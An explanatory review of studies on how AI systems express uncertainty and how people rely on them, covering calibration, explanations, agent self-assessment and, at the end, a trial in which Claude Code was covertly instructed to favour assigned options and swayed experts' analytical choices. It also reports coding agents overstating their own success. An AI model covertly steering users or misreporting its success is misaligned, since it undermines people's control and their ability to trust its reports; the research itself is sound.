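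People judge an AI system's advice better when they have something to inspect, such as its explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants judged claims with help from an AI system. They followed its advice more when its stated certainty was high, but the correctness of the advice had a considerably larger effect. Some said they spotted errors in the system's logic by reading its explanations. Others, who saw no explanation, used the numerical uncertainty as a cue to be more sceptical. Participants had mixed opinions of how useful explanations of the system's uncertainty were, although the researchers had expected these to help people most in deciding whether to agree with it.

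### Words, numbers and shaded text

Warren and colleagues also compared ways of showing confidence. Some participants saw a label reading "high" or "low", some saw the same information in a more prominent speech bubble, and some saw a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw source icons and a sentence in the answer itself, such as a warning that few sources gave the same instructions. The format did not significantly change how accurate people thought the answer was. People trusted the chatbot slightly less with a percentage than with a label, by 0.13 standard deviations, which is too small to matter much in practice.

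Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight chatbot users. Most preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but the interviewees disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so "85% confident" could lead this user to check less: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

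The effect of a phrase also depends on context. *Rel-A.I* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with expressions of confidence or doubt. Reliance on the same phrase, "I'm pretty sure it's…", varied by up to 20% with the subject, the person's earlier experience with the system, how human the system seemed and other aspects of the context. An agent's designer therefore can't assume that a phrase tested in one context will have the same effect in another.

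None of these experiments settles whether words or numbers lead to better decisions. To find out, researchers would have to express the same doubt to one group in words and to another as a number, then count the right and wrong answers each group accepted. Warren and colleagues came closest, but they measured people's impressions instead of which answers they accepted.

If an answer contains several claims, it seems sensible to mark the doubtful ones. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and medical questions much like those in the 2024 experiment. Everyone saw answers written in advance by a language model, half of them right. One group saw no uncertainty. The other three saw it in different forms:

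- a red bar with a single score for the whole answer
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

The shaded words raised people's rate of agreement with the model to 73.0%, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty. They accepted more right answers (88.6% against 82.7%) but also more wrong ones (57.3% against 51.7%), so the shading reassured them without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues act as local reassurance. Perhaps a few red words make the rest of the answer look safe. This kind of shading may also show the wrong thing, because the probability of generating a word need not match the probability that the claim is true.

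The diagram left agreement about the same but reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on the answer's links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% among those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. They were also less confident in their own final answers. The single score for the whole answer slightly reduced people's confidence in their own answers but had no significant effect on agreement or checking. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups, with no significant differences.

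The experiment changed the display (a bar, a diagram or a heat map) along with the level of detail, so the cause of the differences is unclear. The researchers argue that each level requires its own method and display, which is fair as a description of current technology. None of the displays resembled the plain sentence about the delivery charge, which names a specific gap that the manager can fill. The results are a reason to be wary of scores scattered through an answer, but we can learn little from them about that kind of sentence.

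### Fluent explanations and bare probabilities

Agents often report a result with a paragraph of confident reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of this kind with bare probabilities. In the study, 100 university students solved ten visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with a missing panel to work out. Twenty students worked alone. Four other groups of twenty saw a model's answer, either by itself or with one addition: a written explanation, a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the model, or the probability the model gave to each option. The model was wrong on four of the ten puzzles for all four of these groups.

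Students counted as recovering when they rejected a wrong answer and found the right one. Students who read explanations recovered in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), and students who saw probabilities recovered in 30 of 80 (37.5%). Each total of 80 comes from twenty students with four wrong answers each.

This evidence for showing probabilities is weaker than it looks. The test across the four groups that had AI help gave p = .055, just above the usual 5% cut-off. If the type of help made no difference, recovery rates would vary at least this much about 5.5% of the time. The students who saw probabilities also accepted fewer right answers (75.8% compared with 84.2%), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on puzzles of this type. The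 two groups therefore saw different models' mistakes, and one model's may have been easier to spot.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cohen, Feng and Bloch wrote that explanations "substantially suppress" recovery and that displaying probabilities led to "significantly higher accuracy and error recovery". They make neither claim in the latest version, and call the probability group's advantage descriptive.

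It also reports the opposite pattern on another task. Eighty students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with the model again wrong on four questions out of ten. This time the students who read the model's explanations recovered from 47.5% of its errors and accepted 89.2% of its right answers. Those who saw probabilities recovered from 35.0% and accepted 55.0%. Accuracy was 72.5% with explanations and 47.0% with probabilities, a clear and statistically significant difference. (The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

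At least two factors could explain the reversal. Readers can find the flaw in a verbal argument about a verbal problem, but a verbal account of shapes in a grid is hard to compare with the picture. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT questions, because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The models and the explanations differed between the two tasks too, so the experiments cannot show which factor mattered.

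Other experiments suggest that explanations usually do more to make people accept advice than to help them judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). Explanations did worse in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), where they raised reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones, so average accuracy did not improve. People who saw only the model's predictions relied more on the accurate ones than on the inaccurate ones.

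Users' own knowledge also matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool for skin conditions. Lay people were more likely to trust the tool when it gave a persuasive explanation, whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker among people with clinical training.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen and colleagues had 27 students solve visual puzzles in stages, first alone, then with a model's answer, then with an explanation as well. The model's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. With the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

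### Whether doubt prompts checking

Admitting doubt could help even when it doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, if it prompts people to check for themselves. It did so to some extent in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where participants reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of the answers with first-person doubt and 23.0% of the answers without it. Impersonal doubt had a smaller, non-significant effect on searching, though people spent longer on those answers (2.23 minutes compared with 1.84). First-person doubt did not make people click on the links in the answer more often. Of the 186 participants who saw any doubt, eleven said it had led them to use the links and thirteen said it had led them to search.

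A pilot study in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, suggests a much larger effect. A chatbot answered quiz questions with or without "I'm not sure", and each answer had a citation that either supported it or led to an unrelated page. Participants opened the citation 70% of the time when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30% when it did not. After opening a citation, they adopted 58% of the answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

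However, the pilot had only six participants, and the claim that doubt matters more when the citation is unrelated rests on a difference of two answers. Doubt lowered adoption from 60.0% to 50.0% with unrelated citations and from 63.3% to 56.7% with supporting ones. With 60 trials in each condition, those drops are six answers and four answers. Sohn and colleagues also did not report adoption separately for right and wrong answers, and citation type cannot stand in for correctness because a wrong answer can have a relevant citation. The pilot supports the more modest idea that people may open a source when a chatbot admits doubt and the source is one click away. Sohn and colleagues call the chatbot an agent, but it only answered questions.

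Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, also use the word "agents", though they describe people verifying individual responses. They argue that cues such as "I'm not sure…" motivate users to verify, and they studied verification in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. Verification improved user experience. People who checked by reading the agent's own explanation found the process more seamless than people who checked its sources, but reported lower trust and reliance. Their lower trust was not necessarily better calibrated.

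Real conversations show a much weaker link between stated uncertainty and checking. Biswas and Lin classed users' replies in their chatbot transcripts as checking (asking for support), challenging (disputing the answer) or accepting (carrying on). They compared replies to answers with and without uncertainty wording, adjusting for topic, model, answer length and several other factors. After uncertainty wording, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. For example, if 10 users checked for every 100 who accepted after answers without uncertainty wording, there would be 11 per 100 after answers with it.

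The pattern was more distinct in conversations about technical help, where uncertainty wording went with 8% more checking and 14% less challenging, both relative to accepting. One speculative explanation is that a user who reads "this may be a driver problem" has something to ask about and less to dispute. Any causal reading is also speculative, because a chatbot may hedge most on hard questions, which users would query anyway. The transcripts also don't show whether people checked elsewhere, which first-person doubt seemed to encourage in the medical experiment.

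Suggestions to check the answer were more strongly associated with scrutiny than expressions of doubt were. When the chatbot suggested checking, the ratio of checking to accepting was 23% higher and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 24% higher. In general, the topic, purpose and stage of the conversation predicted users' replies better than the features of the chatbot's answer did, though neither predicted them well.

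### Doubt on every answer

Most major chatbots already display a standing disclaimer, and in Biswas and Lin's data, 62% of the responses from Grok, xAI's chatbot, contained uncertainty wording. An expression of doubt that appears on most answers, even a sincere one, can't help users much in telling reliable answers from unreliable ones.

General warnings may still lower trust overall. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a chatbot's limits reduced people's excessive trust in it. In Biswas and Lin's analysis of real conversations, users checked and challenged answers more when the conversation included disclaimers. Villavicencio and colleagues also found that many people who saw no uncertainty display checked the answers anyway, because they already knew that AI makes mistakes. They suggest that this scepticism may reduce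 the effect of an uncertainty display. Nearly all their participants had degrees, and the search tool was built into the page, so ordinary users may check less.

Expressions of doubt seem likely to influence users less as they are repeated, but none of these experiments tested this. A proper test would vary how often the system expressed doubt and follow people for long enough to form habits, whereas most participants saw eight answers or fewer. The position paper *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* gives a theoretical reason to expect users' responses to change. It uses game theory to treat each expression of uncertainty as a move in a repeated interaction, in which users gradually develop policies for when to accept an answer and when to verify it. A sensible user would stop checking the answers the system expressed doubt about if they kept turning out to be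 right.

Another, more immediate drawback of frequent doubt is that it can make people less willing to use the system. In the 2024 experiment, first-person doubt in only four of eight answers had this effect. A designer who wants people to keep using an agent therefore has a reason to remove such wording, even if it makes users more accurate.

For agents, how hard an answer is to check probably matters more than whether the agent says "I'm not sure" or "it's unclear". Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could settle a doubtful answer with about two minutes of searching, and the researchers warn that their yes-or-no questions don't cover more complex tasks, such as planning a trip. The office manager who reads "I'm not sure, but Harlow seems to be the cheapest" would have to repeat most of the agent's search to resolve the doubt, and might well approve the order instead. If the agent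 reports that it could not confirm the delivery charge, the manager can ring Harlow and ask.

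## When an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy

In most of the experiments above, the doubt agents expressed was unrelated to whether their answers were wrong. Expressed doubt can help users decide which answers to check only if an agent expresses it more often when it is wrong. Researchers measure this in two ways, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Calibration error and discrimination

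Calibration error measures how far a system's stated confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort the system's answers into bins by stated confidence, so that all the answers given with 90–100% confidence go together, and so on. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

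calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − share right in bin|

Zero is perfect. Most papers use the name expected calibration error, or ECE.

Discrimination is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that a model can also discriminate by replying "I don't know" to the questions it would have got wrong.

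Suppose three agents each complete 100 tasks and get 80 right. Their user has time to check 20 results and picks the ones with the lowest confidence.

| | Stated confidence | Results that were right | Calibration error | AUC | Errors the user finds (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% on all 100 | 80 of 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 4, on average |
| Agent B | 95% on 80 results, 20% on the other 20 | 76 of 80, 4 of 20 | 0 | 0.88 | 16 |
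| Agent C | 99% on 80 results, 85% on the other 20 | 76 of 80, 4 of 20 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 16 |

Agent A's user might as well choose which results to check at random. Agent C is badly overconfident, since only one in five of its "85%" results is right, yet it helps the user find the same errors as agent B does. Its numbers would still mislead someone deciding whether to check a single result.

Poor calibration is also easier to repair. A developer with a record of agent C's past work can relabel "99%" as 95% and "85%" as 20%, which makes it equivalent to agent B. Relabelling can't help agent A, because its confidence contains no information about which results are wrong.

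### Confidence that doesn't reach the user

A language model may have useful evidence about its accuracy that doesn't appear in its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this evidence reaches users. For multiple-choice questions with options A to D, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

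The study had 301 participants in the United States and used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Participants never saw the model's own confidence. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

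In the first experiment, participants read the models' default explanations. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Participants' confidence did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations at three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") and three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the confidence phrase, in about nine words. Participants' confidence rose at each level as the wording became more confident, for every model and both types of question.

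Participants' confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for this distinction was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the confidence phrase. An agent that ends its run with a page of fluent reasoning may gain trust in the same way, though participants in this study did not read agents' reports.

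The models were told how confident to sound in these explanations, so "I am sure" could appear with an answer to which the model gave a low probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an honest system by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy than with the default explanations, and it better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

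UC Irvine's (2025) summary of the study reports this improvement as a benefit of changing the wording. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did improve people's ratings, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people could search the web, doubt did make them more accurate.

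### Whether better-calibrated numbers change decisions

Many developers treat calibration as a goal in itself, assuming that people will make better use of accurate probabilities. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether people respond to calibration at all. In one task, 150 people saw forecasts of the chance of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and earned small bonuses for approving loans that the borrower repaid and refusing loans that the borrower didn't repay. They rated how likely they would be to approve each loan, saw the system's prediction, and could then change their rating.

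Every participant went through 20 cases, learned the real outcome after each one, and rated their trust in the system. The researchers split them between five versions of the system:

- The original version showed a neural network's probabilities unchanged.
- The calibrated version adjusted those probabilities to match how often the event really happened. This cut calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans.
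- The calibrated and corrected version adjusted them again, to allow for the way people perceive probabilities.
- The corrected version applied that second adjustment to the original probabilities.
- The random version showed probabilities like those in the calibrated and corrected version, but with outcomes drawn at random.

The correction comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In this theory, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. The formula is

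w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where p is the probability a person reads and w(p) is the weight it gets in the decision. Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States. With that value, a stated 90% has the effect of about 79%, and a stated 10% has the effect of about 17%. The correction works backwards, so that a true probability of about 79% appears on the screen as 90% or slightly more.

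Calibration alone changed neither trust nor decisions. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between versions, except that they were lower for the random one. The correlation between the system's predictions and people's decisions was about the same with the original probabilities as with the calibrated ones. In both tasks, it was highest with the calibrated and corrected version, and significantly higher than with every other version except the corrected one in the loan task.

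This null result is less surprising because the calibration method, isotonic regression, never reverses the order of the predicted chances of rain. People who simply cancel more readily when the number is higher would therefore produce much the same correlation with or without calibration. An average error of nine percentage points is also hard to notice in 20 forecasts.

The benefit of the correction is also uncertain, because a higher correlation shows that people followed the predictions more closely, but not whether they cancelled on the right days. The correction works by displaying a number that the developer knows is wrong. A user who kept records would find that "90%" came true about 79% of the time, and might reasonably stop trusting the system. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI system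 overstated its confidence. Overstating confidence could help people who rely too little on advice, but it would make things worse for users who already accept too much.

### From one answer to a long run

An agent's confidence in a multi-step task is harder to get right than its confidence in a single answer. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and any failure spoils the result. If the failures are independent, the chance of success is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Over 50 steps it is 36%, and over 100 steps 13%. For a 90% chance of finishing a 20-step task, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. An agent that is rightly 98% sure of each step could therefore badly mislead its user by reporting the same confidence in the result.

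Real runs have a higher overall chance of success than this multiplication suggests, for two reasons. First, many failures do no lasting harm because the agent can notice them and try again, as when a web page fails to load. Second, failures tend to cluster. An agent asked for the cheapest printer paper may get every later comparison wrong if it misreads the pack size at the start, while a run that starts well may have very few errors. Even so, the last step is not a good guide to the whole run.

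It may not be clear what makes a single step right. Hathidara (2026) argues in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that a long task usually has many valid routes, so several actions could be correct at any point. For example, an agent comparing suppliers can search them in any order. At each step, the user needs to know the probability that the whole run will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. The user or a supervising program could then decide whether to let the agent continue, check its work, or hand the task to a person.

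### How well agents predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked coding agents to estimate the chance of success before, during and after work on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which an agent has to change real software, typically across several files. A second agent built on the same model made the estimate for each task. Before the run, it could read the task and the existing code. After the run, it could also read the finished change but could not run any tests. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

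| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | about 61% | about 62% | about 47% |
| AUC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were heavily overconfident after the run, and their estimates did little to distinguish successes from failures. Reading the finished work seems, if anything, to have made the estimates worse at this, although with 100 tasks the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change draws attention away from how hard the task was. For example, one agent tried to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser and failed. The estimated chance of success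 had risen from 45% before the run, when the concern was that the agent might not know the setting's exact name in the underlying software, to 82% afterward, because the logic "seems sound".

Estimates made during a run were no more useful. The researchers asked for one after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and confidence usually fell as the run went on. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average fell from 58% to 17%, which is below its actual success rate. But confidence fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a user who stopped the agent whenever its confidence fell would have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as ones that were going to fail.

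Telling the agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one case, confidence in a one-line fix for a book catalogue was 85% after an ordinary review but 25% after a bug-hunting review, because another part of the program would still leave the new field out of its output. The fix did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered confidence almost as much when the work was right (11 points) as when it was wrong (12 points), like the blanket warning in the first section. Confidence fell by 8 points for right work and 16 for wrong work with Claude Opus 4.5, and by 5 and 18 with Gemini 3 Pro. Those patterns look more like a targeted warning, but neither difference was statistically significant. The bug-hunting review cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for the ordinary review.

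Kaddour and colleagues also rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates with a standard statistical correction. Calibration error dropped from 0.42 to 0.01, close to perfect. Because rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, the AUC would have stayed at about 0.58. With this correction, GPT-5.2-Codex is a real system much like agent A in the table above. Its average confidence matches its accuracy, but its estimates are nearly useless for choosing which code to review.

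Newer models seem to be better calibrated. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including some newer than those in the coding study. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and working with files, and in τ-bench the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The agents attempted each task five times and rated their confidence at the end.

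The researchers count an agent as predictable if its confidence is a good guide to its success. They report calibration and discrimination separately, and combine them in the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. An agent that fails a task scores 0.81 on it if it was 90% confident and 0.36 if it was 60% confident.

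Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly the Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Part of the gain in calibration may not reflect better self-assessment. If an agent always reports 90% confidence and its success rate rises from 50% to 80%, its calibration error falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while its AUC stays at 0.5.

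Mistakes in the benchmark can also make an agent look overconfident. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents looked worse calibrated on the full set, because an agent that solves a task and is confident in its answer gets marked as confidently wrong when the answer key is wrong. Dropping those tasks was clearly right, but 26 tasks are few for comparing models.

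Agents can be underconfident too. FutureSearch describes a Claude Opus 4.6 agent asked to forecast whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York City's 2025 mayoral election. The agent multiplied the primary turnout of 1.1 million by the usual ratio of 1.22, which gave 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and put the chance at 25%. Turnout exceeded two million. One forecast can't show that an agent is badly calibrated, since events with a 25% chance do happen, but 25% is strangely low when the agent's best estimate was above the threshold. A user who saw only the 25% would have missed that estimate.

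### How training affects stated confidence

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model gets for admitting ignorance. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests is training it to guess. If the tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

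Agents face a version of the same problem. If the reward depends only on whether the code passes its tests or the order goes through, training doesn't reward the agent for stating its confidence accurately. Training on people's ratings could make its stated confidence less accurate if raters prefer answers that sound sure. This is a guess, but participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study trusted confident and lengthy explanations more, whether or not the answer was right.

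One remedy is to reward the stated confidence itself. Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely the whole run was to succeed. The main reward for this was

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Under this rule, the best policy is to report the true probability. If a run has a 60% chance of success, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average, whereas stating 95% earns 0.64. The occasional large penalty for confident failure outweighs the small gains from confident success.

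Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs in three simulated settings: household chores described in text, text adventure games and online shopping. The AUC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. In a comparison on the shopping tasks, six rewards for confidence all gave an AUC of at least 0.82. Rewarding only task success gave 0.56, close to the untrained model's 0.50. This fits the idea that agents don't learn to judge their chances of success just by getting better at the task.

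Step number and output length explain some of the improvement. Long runs tend to fail, and an agent can learn to lower its confidence as a run goes on. On the household and adventure tasks, a formula that used only these two factors predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence did. After Hathidara removed the effect of both factors, the AUC was still 0.63 to 0.81, compared with roughly 0.5 before training.

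Hathidara then trained the agent on live household tasks, which cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. From the first step of a task, the trained agent could recognise whether it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its confidence therefore mainly reflected the task's difficulty. That could help an office manager decide which jobs to hand over, but it would not show whether the agent had made a mistake on a job it usually does well. The model was small and the settings were simple, so a larger agent might learn more, or might already do some of this without special training.

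### What developers ask of their models

Developers have begun to write rules about uncertainty. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one of several ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, along with controlling side effects and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company had added principles for agents a month earlier, including one on disclosing irreversible actions. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In its constitution, the equivalent document for Claude models, Anthropic also asks for calibrated confidence and openness about it.

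These documents describe the companies' aims. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec "a north star" and present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. Such tests are necessary because an agent told to express uncertainty could comply by hedging every report.

Developers are also removing caveats. The March 2026 release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant list fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" among its improvements. To drop routine caveats but keep the ones on wrong answers, a model must be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones reliably. The coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study mostly could not do this.

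An agent can name a specific gap in its work, such as a delivery charge it didn't confirm, even if its stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy, because it only has to report what happened during the run.

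## Presenting an output as a recommendation

An agent that has found a gap in its work still has to present the rest of its findings. Suppose the paper-buying agent has compared six suppliers for an order of 40 reams. Harlow charges £124, plus a delivery fee that the agent could not confirm. Benton, the next cheapest, charges £132 including delivery. The agent could present these findings to the office manager in at least five ways, which differ in how much they leave the manager to decide.

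### One result in five forms

| Form | Wording | What the manager still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Report | "I compared six suppliers. Harlow charges £124 plus delivery, which I could not confirm. Benton charges £132 including delivery." | Draw a conclusion and act on it |
| Assertion | "Harlow is the cheapest supplier." | Believe it or not, then act |
| Recommendation | "I suggest Harlow, which is £8 cheaper than Benton before delivery. If Harlow charges more than £8 for delivery, Benton is better. Which should I order from?" | Accept the proposal or change it |
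| List of options | "Harlow: £124 plus delivery. Benton: £132 including delivery. Which would you like?" | Compare the two and choose |
| Action already taken | "I have ordered 40 reams from Harlow." | Let the order stand or cancel it |

A report describes what the agent did and found. An assertion makes a claim that facts can refute, such as "Harlow is the cheapest supplier", which would be false if Harlow charged £12 for delivery. A recommendation proposes an option, gives the reasons for it and what they depend on, and leaves the decision to the user. A list of options also leaves the user to compare them, even if the agent has already cut six suppliers to two. Once the agent has placed the order, the manager is unlikely to think about cancelling it unless something looks odd.

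Agents often mix these forms. "I have ordered from Harlow, which was £8 cheaper than Benton before delivery" combines an action with part of a report. Reliance depends on whether the user can still choose and whether the message includes any information on which to base that choice.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people pick AI advisers, similarly distinguishes between consulting an AI system, having it draft something, and having it act on the user's behalf. Users keep different amounts of control in each case. Earlier research cited in the study suggests that people may be especially reluctant to delegate morally weighty decisions, and that delegating can shift accountability.

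An agent that writes only "I recommend Harlow" leaves the decision to the manager but gives the manager nothing to decide with. This is a bare conclusion, politely worded. It is even less informative than "Harlow is the cheapest supplier", which at least includes the standard the agent used. Adding a reason may not help either, because "I recommend Harlow because it offers the best value" adds little beyond the agent's preference. A reasonable test is whether the user, after reading the message, could name a fact that would change the recommendation. With the version in the table, the manager could name a delivery charge above £8.

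### The argument for recommendations

The case for presenting results as recommendations goes like this:

- The form signals that the decision belongs to the user.
- Users therefore weigh the proposal instead of simply accepting it.
- Users know relevant things that the agent does not.
- So users who get recommendations rely on the agent more appropriately than users who get bare conclusions.

For example, the manager may know that Harlow's paper jammed the printer last spring, which the agent could not have found on any website. The manager may not think of this until the paper arrives, unless the agent proposes Harlow and asks before ordering.

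The argument can fail at several points. A user can know that the decision is theirs and still approve the proposal without considering it. Another user might weigh it carefully but know nothing that the agent doesn't. The manager might know about the jammed printer but not think of it, because all the agent's reasons are about price.

The conclusion is also a comparison, so to support it directly, an experiment would have to give some people a recommendation and others the same content as a bare conclusion, then count the good and bad results each group accepted.

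### Anthropic's judgment-calls trial

The most direct evidence on whether users weigh an agent's proposals comes from a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code, runs the numbers and offers advice, while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics used to work out what caused what.

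Each participant spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code. A fictional farming cooperative offered its members an advisory service, and about 40% of them had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it, and would roll it out if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. It had not said how to measure productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the choices that the analysts had to make on the way to an answer:

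- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs
- compare how farms changed over time (a method called difference-in-differences), or compare their levels directly and adjust for other differences
- estimate the effect on the enrolled farms, or on the whole membership
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more

A competent analyst could defend either option in each pair, and each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

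For each participant and each choice, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour, called its lean. A coin flip also set whether the agent would lean towards rolling out or discontinuing in its final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for its side without falsifying data, but allowed it to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants did not know that the agent had a lean.

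Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the figure for each decision: 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for which farms to cover.

Some of that agreement is luck. Because a coin flip determines which option the agent favours, an analyst who would have chosen yield per hectare anyway agrees with the agent half the time. The researchers compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured the alternative. If analysts agree with the agent 86% of the time whichever option it favours, those shares are 86% and 14%, a difference of 72 percentage points. So the coin flip determined about 72 of every 100 choices,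 assuming that nobody went against the agent just to be contrary. Analysts would have made the other 28 choices regardless, and the agent happened to favour 14 of them.

This was one of four effects that the researchers registered, meaning that they publicly specified what they would measure.

| What the agent's lean might affect | Size of the effect | p | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
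| The option chosen on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | < .001 | Yes |
| The final recommendation to the board | +17 points | .069 | No |
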